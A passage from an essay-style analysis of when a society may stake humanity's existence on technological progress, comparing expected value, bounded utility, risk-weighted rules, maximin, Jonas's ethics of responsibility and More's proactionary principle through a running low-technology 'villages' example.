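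When groups can act alone, the rule can lead one of them to take the gamble too early for humanity as a whole. A government that expects to be destroyed in a war may put the risk to its own survival at 1% a year, although the risk to humanity's is only 0.1%. If the danger of the step falls by 10% a year, that government should go ahead once the danger reaches 9%, while humanity should wait until it reaches 0.9%. A partial improvement in safety could then do harm, by making the gamble attractive to the government while it is still far too dangerous for everyone else.

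### Learning while there is still a way back

Waiting may also reveal how dangerous a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back.

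In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of a disaster is 20% at the start. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so each year without one slightly lowers the estimated chance. The estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the sectors with the least potential for harm should adopt first, and that adoption should start slowly and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year.

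It takes almost 60 years if the technology improves by 3.8% a year. Faster improvement promises more benefits, but it justifies slower adoption for two reasons. They assume that more capable technology also does more damage when misused. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small share of them. Bostrom made a similar point about delay in 2003. When the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, they find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

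The model suits technologies whose failures people can survive and study. Nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, and a society cannot confine it to a few sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that knowledge about the danger builds up at the same rate however few sectors adopt the technology. They point out in defense that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is reasonable when somebody is already using it, but a world of farmers would probably learn nothing about engineered viruses that way. The model therefore supports adopting a new technology slowly but gives little support for refusing it.

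Economists call the ability to make an investment later a real option, which is valuable because the investor can learn more before committing. Standard theory predicts that great uncertainty makes people wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are instead accelerating their development of advanced AI, despite acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which each side tries to move before the other. A side that expects its rival to move first gains little by waiting.

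New information has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose the villagers think the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and a short wait would tell them which. If their break-even risk is 99%, they would go ahead either way, so the information is worth nothing. Someone with a break-even risk of 80% would stay in the villages if the risk turned out to be 90%, so the information improves their prospects by 10%. On the total view, the main reason to wait is to make the step safer, and learning that it is dangerous helps only if the society can then reduce the danger.

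Another reason to keep options open, according to Bostrom, is that people may be mistaken about what is valuable. He thinks humanity should preserve and improve its ability to recognize value and steer toward it. That counts against extinction and also against a society that permanently fixes its knowledge at a pre-industrial level, since such a society could never act on a discovery that it had chosen badly.

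Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket. A rocket can stay on the launch pad or in space for a long time, but in midair it is burning fuel, and if it slows down to hover it will eventually crash. Bostrom puts present-day humanity in midair. The villagers are still on the launch pad, so they can wait far longer.

### Pauses that go wrong

A pause can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom imagines a short moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban." When the launch date arrives, he suggests, people might think "not today," like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors may then prefer the same. Competition would usually break such a pattern, but it couldn't under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, because work could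 not continue anywhere else. A more effective halt is therefore more likely to last too long, and a low-technology state requires a halt that holds everywhere.

In the standing example, ignoring the small loss from the delay itself, a pause that would cut the risk from 20% to 10% is worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. If the pause would cut the risk only to 19%, that chance must be below about 1.25%. This test is much stricter than the one for the length of the wait, and it will decide whether most pauses are worthwhile.

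The controls that enforce a pause can also do lasting damage. Forethought gives the example of a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from engineered weapons, but would make every later age 5% worse by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. Under maxipok, humanity should form that government, even though the future would be worth 95% of its potential instead of 99%. In the standing example, a permanent loss of 5% is as bad as a delay of about 50,000 years, so the way a society enforces a pause can easily matter more than the pause's length.

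Another pause fails because nobody learns anything during it. The low-technology state is close to being such a pause by definition, since knowledge hardly grows in it. If the risk is still 20% after 10,000 years in the villages, the society has lost about 1% of the gamble's value without making the gamble any safer. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a single idle century would lower its chance of success by almost a tenth. Waiting would make the villagers safer only if they made some kind of progress in the meantime, perhaps in law, philosophy or cooperation between regions.

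Learning is easier during a halt to one technology, such as the ban on superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because the rest of science can continue. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates, with great uncertainty, that each year of safety research would lower the risk from such AI by about one percentage point. It puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 0.001 percentage points a year. The paper's strongest reason for haste is that safe AI might help control the dangers of other new technologies, such as synthetic biology. Halting those technologies too would remove much of that reason, but it would be far harder to enforce.

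One mistake is to treat a choice of when to gamble as a choice between now and never. Someone who defends a gamble with a 20% risk by pointing out that 20% is far below 99% has compared it with staying in the villages forever. If the society could reduce the risk to 19% by waiting a century, the 99% is irrelevant and the society should wait. The opposite mistake is to use *Astronomical Waste* as a reason never to go ahead. The paper's case for waiting depends on a good future after the delay.

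Some choices are now or never, or may become so. A rival may act first, or a society may use up a resource that it needs for progress. On the total view, losing the opportunity is as bad as a pause that becomes permanent, so the same limit applies. If waiting would halve a 20% risk but carries more than an 11% chance of losing the opportunity for good, the society should accept the 20% risk and go ahead now.

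## Choosing a rule for risking everything

Almost every verdict so far comes from the rule of choosing the option with the higher expected value. Someone could accept every value and probability in the running example and still reject this rule, because they think the permanent loss of everything should be weighted by more than its probability.

The table compares the break-even risk under four rules. Leaving out population makes success 5 times as good as village life, instead of 100 times. Using the satisfaction surveys as well makes it only about 1.5 times as good.

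| Rule | What it does | Total view | Ignoring population | Ignoring population, using the surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Weights each outcome by its probability | 99% | 80% | 32% |
| Bounded utility | Does the same, but puts an upper limit on value | 49.5% | 40% | 16% |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | Gives worse outcomes extra weight | 90% | 55% | 18% |
| Maximin | Compares only the worst outcomes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

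Unless the rule is maximin, the choice of rule affects how much risk is acceptable no more than the choice of values does. With the survey figures, expected value allows less risk than bounded utility does on the total view.

### Double or nothing

The usual argument for maximizing expected value is that gains and losses average out over many gambles. An insurance company can rely on this because no single claim ruins it, but a society that gambles its existence and loses has no later gambles to offset the loss. A better argument is that the rule treats equal changes in risk equally, so cutting the risk of extinction from 50% to 49% is worth as much as cutting it from 1% to zero. The rule is also closely tied to the total view, which ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that some of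 the best arguments for the total view assume expected value. Someone persuaded by those arguments cannot easily accept the total view and reject expected value.

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, a committed utilitarian who then headed the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of gaining a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the two Earths did not interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway. Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

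Each round raises expected value by 2%, because 51% of 2 is 1.02. After ten rounds, expected value is up 22%, and the chance that anyone is still alive is 0.12%, or one in 840. If people do survive, they have 1,024 Earths. After a hundred rounds, expected value is seven times its original level, and the chance of survival is below 1 in 10²⁹.

Bankman-Fried's reply is arithmetically correct, but the problem remains. A 51% chance of doubling what the players have is always worth more in expectation than keeping it, so players who maximize expected value never stop and are certain to lose everything. A society that judged each new technology separately could play the same game without realizing it.

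### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas show that the trouble goes beyond expected value. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and continues in the same way. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny increase in risk, so it seems foolish to refuse. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

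Every rule for comparing gambles has an unwelcome consequence in this story. Under a *reckless* rule, it is better to give up any sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Under a *timid* rule, it is sometimes wrong to accept a tiny increase in risk even for an unlimited gain. A rule that avoids both problems must rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C, so every swap could be an improvement even though the last ticket is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas do not favor that solution, and most of their paper is about the drawbacks of recklessness and timidity.

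Maximizing expected value is reckless unless value has an upper limit. One problem with this arises in the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Yet every prize is finite, so under this rule a winner should always want to exchange the prize for a new ticket, however large the prize is. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any reckless rule leads to a similar result, unless it violates the more basic principle that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

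In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities. This would hardly affect the standing example, because at the break-even risk of 99%, success still has a 1% chance, which is far too large to ignore. A cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would matter only for much larger prizes, such as Bostrom's 10³⁴ years of life, where it would limit the acceptable risk to 99.99%. Any cutoff also has the absurd result that a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would count for less than a chance just above it of creating one.

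### An upper limit on value

Timidity follows naturally if value has an upper limit. Jones's γ can limit how good a year is for one person, but the limit here applies to the whole future. Let V be the total welfare in a future, and let its utility, the number that goes into the expected-value sum, be

u = V / (V + 5 × 10¹⁴).

Utility is zero at extinction and approaches 1 as V grows. The village future has a utility of 0.5 and success about 0.99, so the break-even risk is 1 − 0.5/0.99, or about 49.5%. Even an infinitely good success would justify a risk of at most 50%. The villagers would also refuse the first round of Cowen's game, since a 51% chance of doubling their future has an expected utility of 0.34, less than the 0.5 they get from keeping it.

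This fits the common feeling that a million good years already contain much of what matters. But the 49.5% depends on the constant in the formula, which is the amount of welfare that puts a future halfway to the limit, and nobody has a good way to choose it. The break-even risk is 9% if the constant is 5 × 10¹³ and 98% if it is 5 × 10¹⁶.

Strangely, the answer also depends on events nobody can affect. Suppose astronomers learn that a long-dead civilization in a remote galaxy enjoyed as much welfare as success would bring to humanity. Adding that welfare to all three outcomes raises the break-even risk from 49.5% to 98%, because the villagers' million years become a small addition to a larger total. News of a dead civilization seems a poor reason for villagers to accept double the risk of extinction. Beckstead and Thomas think every timid rule has this kind of problem, unless people can justify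 leaving distant welfare out.

A limit on value can also make people absurdly cautious about ordinary odds. In another of their examples, one coin toss leads to either 10 billion happy years or an hour of misery. The other leads to either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. If 10 billion happy years is close enough to the limit, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happiness.

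### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the values of outcomes as they are and changes the weights on their probabilities. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains the idea with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first reserve because she doesn't want to risk seeing nothing.

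Under Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, the calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two outcomes, this gives

X + r(1 − p) × (H − X),

where r is the function that turns probabilities into weights. If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person uses a function that shrinks them, such as r(q) = q². An even chance of 100 birds then has a weight of 1/4 and is worth only 25 certain ones.

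In the standing example, X is zero, so the gamble is worth (1 − p)²H. This equals L when (1 − p)² is 1/100. The chance of success is then 10%, so the break-even risk is 90%.

The best-known evidence for such a rule is the Allais paradox, which Mogensen (2024) sets out in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the prizes can make both choices maximize expected utility. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice requires 11% of the utility of $1 million to exceed 10% of the utility of $5 million, and the second requires the opposite. With squared probabilities, both choices make sense as long as $5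 million has between about 1.2 and 3 times the utility of $1 million.

Philosophers disagree about whether people who choose this way are rational or have made a common mistake. Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have both argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. Buchak (2020) defends her rule against them in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

The rule reduces the acceptable risk less than its reputation for caution might suggest. Mogensen reports Buchak's view that it is reasonable to care about the worse half of the possible results up to about five times as much as the better half. If r is a power of q, that limit corresponds to a power of about 2.6. When the prize is a hundred times the status quo, the break-even risk is then 83%, even with the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable.

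Squaring probabilities can also lead to reckless bets. Someone who follows this rule would refuse Cowen's game but accept a version in which the winner gets four Earths for each one staked, because 0.51² × 4 is 1.04. After ten rounds of that game, the chance of survival is again 0.12%.

### When caution favors extinction

Buchak's rule reduces the acceptable risk much more when some futures are worse than extinction. Suppose again that 1 in 100 failures leads to a future ten times as bad as success is good, and the rest lead to extinction. Under expected value, the break-even risk is 90%. Under Buchak's rule with squared probabilities, it is 63%.

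Pettigrew uses this feature of the rule to argue that cautious people may have to prefer extinction to survival. He imagines a donor choosing between a charity that works to prevent human extinction and one that works to bring it about painlessly. If humanity survives, its future will most likely be mediocre. But there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of extraordinary happiness, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of equally extreme misery, perhaps because a small group enslaves everyone else. Preventing extinction makes all these futures slightly more likely.

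A donor who maximizes expected value should help prevent extinction, because the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one. Suppose instead that the donor uses r(q) = q^1.5, a moderate degree of caution that makes an even chance of 100 birds worth about 35 certain ones. The happy future, as the best outcome, then has a weight of about 1 in 32 million, and the miserable future, as the worst, about 1 in 7 million. The misery counts nearly five times as much as the happiness, so the donor should support extinction.

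Progress can also look worse than extinction in the standing example. Suppose it has a 40% chance of success, a 50% chance of extinction, and a 10% chance of a future as bad as success is good. Its expected value is 30% of H, but with squared probabilities its risk-weighted value is slightly below zero, so certain extinction would be better. The villages are better than either, as long as they stay safe and pleasant. For a society that can remain in them, Pettigrew's argument therefore supports avoiding progress rather than dying out.

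In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh give a similar reply for a world without that option. They argue that extinction is not the only way to avoid a miserable future, since people could work directly against the causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two actions would reduce the chance of misery equally, they think the one that makes good futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely. They also doubt that anyone could end humanity peacefully. Realistic attempts would involve war, engineered diseases or other disasters, which could leave survivors in the kind of future the donor wanted to prevent.

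This is a strong objection to the policy but a weaker one to the ranking, because Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that early extinction might still be better than late extinction if those were the only options. Pettigrew's ranking also depends on his numbers. With the same degree of caution, it reverses if knowledge, art and other goods make the happy future about two and a half times as valuable. He does not recommend that anyone fund extinction, and he is undecided about which of his assumptions to give up.

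His second argument concerns people who are not cautious themselves. He imagines eight climbers roped together, whose leader must decide whether to go on. Five would accept the danger and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people dislike risk, so even a bold donor might have to choose extinction on humanity's behalf. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case better. They add that the choice itself may affect whether future people are cautious or bold, so there is no fixed set of attitudes to respect. Mogensen objects that respecting people's attitudes means asking what a gamble is worth to each of them, a question that has no answer for someone who will exist only if the gamble turns out a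 certain way.

Buchak's rule can also make a useful ability look harmful. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that civilizations on two planets will either all become utopias, with 70% probability, or all become equally bad dystopias. With squared probabilities, this gamble is slightly worse than having no civilization. Humanity therefore plans to die out, but if it waited first, it would have an even chance of developing a way to prevent civilization on the other planet too.

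Waiting lowers the chance of the best result, a utopia on the other planet, from 70% to 35%, and squaring these chances lowers its weight from 49% to 12%. The weight of the worst result falls only from 51% to 28%. Under the rule, dying out at once is therefore better than waiting, although waiting might prevent a gamble that is unacceptable under the same rule. A society that used the rule could have reason to reject a delay that would help it avoid an unacceptable risk.

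### Looking only at the worst outcome

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Progress could end in extinction, but in the standing example staying in the villages cannot, so under maximin no chance of extinction is small enough to accept. Maximin is the extreme case of Buchak's rule. The break-even risk is 37% if r(q) is q¹⁰ and 4.5% if r(q) is q¹⁰⁰, and it approaches zero as the exponent increases.

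Maximin doesn't require anyone to estimate probabilities. But it would forbid a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction even if the reward were an end to the deaths of children. It also doesn't clearly favor the villages once natural dangers count. An asteroid could kill everyone there next year, so both options would have immediate extinction as their worst outcome, and maximin would rank them equally.

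Defenders of precaution usually limit where it applies. Taleb (2014) reserves the precautionary principle for harms that could spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. In those cases, people who want to act must show that the action is almost certainly safe. They don't have to prove that the risk is zero, but the standard still rules out any gamble like the one in the standing example.

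The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed more detailed limits in 2006, based on John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. He thought it was reasonable to follow the rule when:

- people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee;
- the other options have outcomes they could not accept; and
- all the outcomes they consider are realistic.

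Hopster notes that other writers have similar versions of the last condition, including one called an "anti-paranoia requirement." This condition excludes the asteroid case because extinction next year is far-fetched, but it doesn't exclude extinction at some point in a million years of village life. Extinction caused by progress is clearly an unacceptable outcome, and the probabilities are hardly reliable when the estimates from Clancy's two groups of forecasters differ by a factor of about 140.

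The difficult question is whether the villagers care about gains above the minimum, which depends on what their lives are like. If nearly half of the children die and their parents would give almost anything to save them, the villagers care very much about what progress could bring, and maximin is the wrong rule. If life is decent, as the satisfaction surveys suggest, they may care little about becoming richer, and maximin becomes more reasonable. Maximin never suits the total view in the running example, where success is a hundred times as good as the guaranteed minimum.

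When the condition does hold, however, maximin adds little, because the small size of the gain already justifies most of the caution. If success would be only 1% better than village life, the break-even risk under expected value is about 1%. Maximin still makes a difference when people cannot tell whether the risk is above or below 1%, which is the situation Gardiner had in mind.

Two papers dispute his conditions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that his principle matches people's intuitions about standard environmental cases. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution but bases it on aversion to risk, not on a dislike of unknown probabilities. On that view, precaution need not consider only the worst case, and a rule like Buchak's can support it while still counting large gains.

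### If survival had infinite value

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng considered a way to reach maximin's answer while still using expected value. If humanity's expected future welfare is infinite, even a tiny risk of extinction carries an infinite expected loss, so no finite gain could justify it. Ng describes refusing every such risk as being "extremely cautious." The argument would apply even to people who care much less about future generations than about themselves, because a thousandth of infinity is still infinite.

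Let P(t) be the probability that humanity survives to time t, and w(t) its total welfare per year at that time. Its expected welfare is

∫ P(t)w(t) dt,

added up from now onward. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant r, and welfare starts at w₀ and grows at a rate i, this equals

w₀ / (r − i)

when r is greater than i, and is infinite otherwise. Growth has to be slower than the rate at which survival becomes less likely, or the total never stops rising.

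Ng guessed that r was about 0.01% a year, and Ng (2016) treated that figure as an upper limit. World population alone was growing by more than 1% a year when he wrote the earlier paper, so the formula seems to give an infinite total. He replied that such growth cannot last. At 1% a year, population would be about 10⁸⁶ times larger after 20,000 years, and human bodies would need more matter than exists within 20,000 light-years. Even at the speed of light, doubling the travel time puts only about eight times as much matter within reach, and exponential growth eventually outpaces that.

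Welfare per person has limits too, because a brain can feel only so much happiness. Ng allowed that genetic engineering might raise that limit a millionfold or even a trillionfold. But beyond some point, greater happiness would need larger brains, and the shortage of matter would limit welfare again. He concluded that expected welfare is enormous but finite, and that people should be very cautious but not extremely cautious. For example, if the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare, a gain worth one year justifies a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 of losing that future.

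The physical limits prevent welfare from growing exponentially forever, but they make the total finite only if humanity is certain to end. Ng's formula makes the end certain by assuming a constant yearly risk, which he chose because nobody knows how the risk will change. But if the time of perils hypothesis is true and the risk falls quickly enough, humanity has some chance of surviving forever. Any chance of an endless good future, however small, makes the expected total infinite, even if welfare never grows. Ng pointed out that the universe may be finite, in which case it must eventually run down. But he accepted that nobody knows whether it is, so this possibility does not rule out an infinite expected total.

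Beckstead and Thomas show that the same difficulty affects reckless rules in general. If some finite prize is large enough to justify giving up a sure thing for a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning it, an infinite prize must be large enough too. People who follow such a rule should prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any certain finite good. The timid rules Beckstead and Thomas examine, including bounded utility, avoid this result.

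The possibility of infinite value need not favor caution when a society chooses between villages and progress. Ng's argument for caution applies when the future at risk already has infinite expected value. If natural dangers or the aging Sun will eventually end the villages, while a successful technological society might last forever, only progress has infinite expected value, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. If both futures might be endless, both have infinite expected value, and comparing those values cannot settle the choice.

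## Asking whether anyone may stake humanity's existence

Rules for risk compare outcomes and their probabilities, but they leave out who takes the risk and whether the people exposed to it have agreed. A surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient, even if the operation was in the patient's interest and went well. Likewise, a gamble on progress could be acceptable by every calculation so far and still be wrong to impose on everyone. Haggstrom made this kind of objection when he complained about consent.

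But nobody could drive a car or light a fire if every risk to others required their consent. So there has to be some line between ordinary risks and those nobody has the right to take. Jonas drew the best-known one in the second chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

### The wager in every action

Jonas begins by rejecting the idea that people may stake only what belongs to them, because no one could live by it. Human lives are so entangled that almost anything one person does risks something that belongs to someone else, and doing nothing is also a wager. He therefore accepts that people will sometimes stake what belongs to others, and blames them only if they do it thoughtlessly or risk something important for a trivial goal.

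Jonas is stricter about wagers that stake everything other people have, including their lives. Nobody may make such a wager for their own benefit. A statesman may risk his nation's existence by going to war, but only to escape a terrible future and never to win a magnificent one, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He thinks the great risks of technology fail this test, since people take them to improve a condition that is already bearable.

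Jonas allows no exception for gambles that stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole," in the English edition's wording. A leader who risks his nation knows that other people will survive if he loses, and he can presume that the citizens he acts for agree. Nobody can presume that future people agree never to exist. Even if they somehow did, Jonas would disregard it, because he believes humanity has an unconditional duty to go on existing and no right to suicide, though an individual may have one.

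Like Bostrom, Jonas compares humanity to a patient, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a sick person may choose a promising operation that could kill them, but that humanity must make do with poor remedies if the cure could end its existence.

### Believing the bad forecast

Nobody can confidently predict the distant effects of a new technology, so people can usually find a forecast that suits them. Under the heading "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis," Jonas proposes that people give more weight to the bad forecast whenever the danger is apocalyptic, and he offers three arguments.

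One argument against the gamble is that it can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. Evolution's failures don't endanger all life because each step is small. Technology compresses many small steps into a few enormous ones and leaves little time to correct mistakes.

Another argument is that technical developments gain momentum and soon outrun the plans of the people who began them. People lose their freedom to choose after the first step, so caution has to come at the start.

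Jonas's last argument is about the abilities evolution has already given people to recognize truth, judge what is valuable and act freely. Anyone who wants to improve humanity relies on these abilities to decide what would be an improvement, so it makes no sense to stake them. Jonas calls their loss infinite and any gain from progress finite, and concludes that nobody can weigh one against the other.

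The argument from chance is the weakest, because inventors aim at what they want and most failed inventions harm few people. It is a better argument for small, reversible steps than for taking none. The argument from momentum is much stronger for a society of farmers, who have not yet taken the first step. The appeal to infinite loss has the same problem as Ng's, because an asteroid could cause that loss even if people stayed in villages.

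For Jonas, a danger should stop research only if it is serious and well founded. But it doesn't have to be likely, and people should treat it as if it were certain. This makes his rule far stricter than Gardiner's conditions for precaution, which apply only when people care little about what they could gain. In an earlier lecture, *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that people's power to act has outgrown their power to predict, so acting responsibly now includes admitting ignorance.

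### Whether village life is bearable

The villagers might ask for the exception that Jonas allows a nation at war. Nearly half of their children die before puberty, and parents who want to prevent those deaths are hardly seeking a paradise. Jonas concedes that people in general misery could reasonably stake what they have, because they would lose little if the attempt failed.

Even so, village life is probably bearable in Jonas's sense. People lived with it for nearly all of history, and those in today's small-scale societies often say they are satisfied. Jonas also recalls desperate refugee couples in the Hitler years who thought it wrong to bring children into such a world, but he rejects that reasoning for humanity as a whole. He holds that the duty to keep humanity in existence comes first, and that people then have to make the conditions fit for it. A farmer in the poorest village also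 has the same capacity for truth, judgment and freedom as anyone else, and this capacity is what Jonas most wants to protect.

A better answer to the parents is that they can save their children without risking everyone's life. Clean water, soap and vaccination would prevent many of the deaths, and none of them could plausibly cause extinction. The world has already eliminated most of these child deaths without an engineered virus or a superintelligent machine. On this reading, the villagers may leave the low-technology state but must stop before the dangerous inventions. That would be close to the older role of technology Jonas describes in the 1972 lecture, a measured response to necessity rather than an endless advance.

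The middle course is attractive, but it depends on a society being able to stop. If Jonas is right about technology's momentum, a society that learns enough biology to make vaccines may be unable to refuse the next discovery. Von Neumann's doubt about separating useful techniques from harmful ones also applies, as does the danger of stopping halfway.

### Whether the essence of humanity includes inquiry

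Jonas's ban on staking humanity's essence also covers cases where people survive but lose what makes them human. He had in mind technologies that might redesign them. A permanent low-technology state raises a similar worry, because its rulers or customs would have to keep some 30,000 generations from making discoveries.

A capacity is different from its results. Villagers without telescopes can still reason, argue and tell truth from falsehood. Jonas describes human nature as already sound, needing no future achievement to complete it, so he would not object to a society merely because it knew little.

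Jonas would object to a low-technology state that punished curiosity or trained children not to feel it. He imagines future people who have lost their dignity and do not mind, and he denies that their happiness would excuse the generation responsible. Their failure to protest would be "the gravest accusation," in the English translation quoted in a Claremont Review of Books review. By that standard, high scores on a satisfaction survey could not justify a state that kept people content by preventing them from asking questions.

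Jonas's rule therefore permits a low-technology society that each generation freely chooses to continue. Such a society can't be relied on to last a million years, because any generation may choose differently. If its founders tried to guarantee its survival by force or indoctrination, they would be staking humanity's essence to protect its existence.

### The risk of staying put

An absolute ban is also hard to apply when every option carries some chance of extinction. Anthony Tiarsmith (2013), who defends a modified version of Jonas's ethics in the dissertation *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, points out that giving up modern technology is as uncertain as gambling on it. A society that gave it up would also lose tools that might save it from a natural catastrophe.

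One repair is to choose whichever option gives humanity the best chance of continuing to exist. The choice then depends on the natural extinction rate. At a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the villagers have a 32% chance of lasting a million years. If success would remove natural dangers and create no new ones, progress gives humanity a better chance of surviving that long whenever its total risk is below 68%.

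Nature may be much safer than that. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent (2003), puts the risk of extinction from a large asteroid at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. If asteroids were the only danger, the villagers would have at least a 99% chance of lasting a million years, and progress would be safer only if its total risk were below 1%. A rule that aims only to preserve humanity could therefore require a gamble with a 50% risk of extinction if the natural risk is high enough, or forbid one with a 2% risk if the natural risk is low.

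Jonas's defenders could say that people are responsible for the dangers they create, but not for natural ones such as asteroids. Most people accept some version of this. Kent observes that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would win little sympathy by pointing out how many others die of natural causes. But this defense is weaker for a society that gives up the means of deflecting asteroids, since its members have chosen to remain exposed.

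### Putting the burden of proof on caution

The futurist Max More proposed nearly the reverse of Jonas's rule in *The Proactionary Principle*, a statement drafted after a conference in 2004. He thinks the freedom to innovate is so valuable that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to prove the restriction is justified. In his view, people should count the opportunities they would lose as well as the harms they would avoid, treat natural and technological risks alike, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should consider restrictions only when the possible harm is serious and reasonably probable.

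When nobody can prove much, the decision depends on which side bears the burden of proof. Jonas and More would therefore disagree about the villagers even with the same evidence, with Jonas having them stay and More having them go.

More objects that advocates of precaution imagine the worst about a new technology while assuming that refusing it won't be disastrous. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the villages as perfectly safe. His historical examples are less relevant to Jonas's ban. He argues that a strict precautionary rule would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays, but none of these could have killed everyone, so the ban would not have covered them.

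More's criteria do not make clear how much priority to give the risk of extinction. He gives priority to threats that are immediate, more certain or irreversible, and extinction from a future technology is irreversible but distant and uncertain. He gives less weight to harms that people can adapt to, but nobody can adapt to extinction. He also values progress because people learn by acting, which requires that they survive their mistakes. A defender of the principle, interviewed in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, sums it up as "No pain, no gain," which is sensible advice when the people harmed survive to benefit.

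The revised version of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) favors measures with the highest payoff relative to their costs. For a society deciding whether to risk extinction, this amounts to something like maximizing expected value, which in the running example means accepting a risk of up to 99%. The principle therefore adds little to the earlier calculations except a presumption in favor of going ahead, and that presumption is hardest to defend when a mistake would be irreversible.

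### Consent from people who do not exist

Future people cannot consent to either the gamble or continued poverty, so the absence of consent counts against both choices. If the villages last a million years, about 8 trillion children will die before puberty, and nobody will have asked them or their parents whether safety was worth the sacrifice.

The loss to people who are never born does not count equally with the loss to later villagers, because only the villagers will exist and be able to complain. Jonas agrees that someone who does not exist has no rights, not even a right to be born. But if morality depended only on complaints, it would strangely favor the gamble, because staying in the low-technology state would leave trillions of people with a grievance, while extinction would wrong only the 500 million who died.

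Tiarsmith finds a similar paradox in the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. A generation fails its successors if it leaves them a depleted world, but seems to fail nobody if it depletes the world so badly that no successors are born. To avoid this paradox, Jonas holds that humanity ought to exist whether or not any particular person has a claim to be born. Tiarsmith thinks Jonas's proof of that duty fails and offers another: if any conduct is truly required, people must also be required not to destroy the conditions that make such conduct possible, including the existence of beings able to act morally.

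That argument supports a weaker conclusion than Jonas wanted. It gives people a reason to keep humanity in existence, but someone could accept it and still think a slight risk was worth taking to save a great many children.

Consent is more useful for deciding who should have the choice. Villagers who dislike their condition can take up progress later, unless someone has made that impossible, but nobody can undo extinction. Leaving the decision open to each generation therefore respects future people more than staking their existence or binding them to a permanent ban. However, the child deaths continue for as long as each generation leaves the choice to the next.

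### Who gains and who decides

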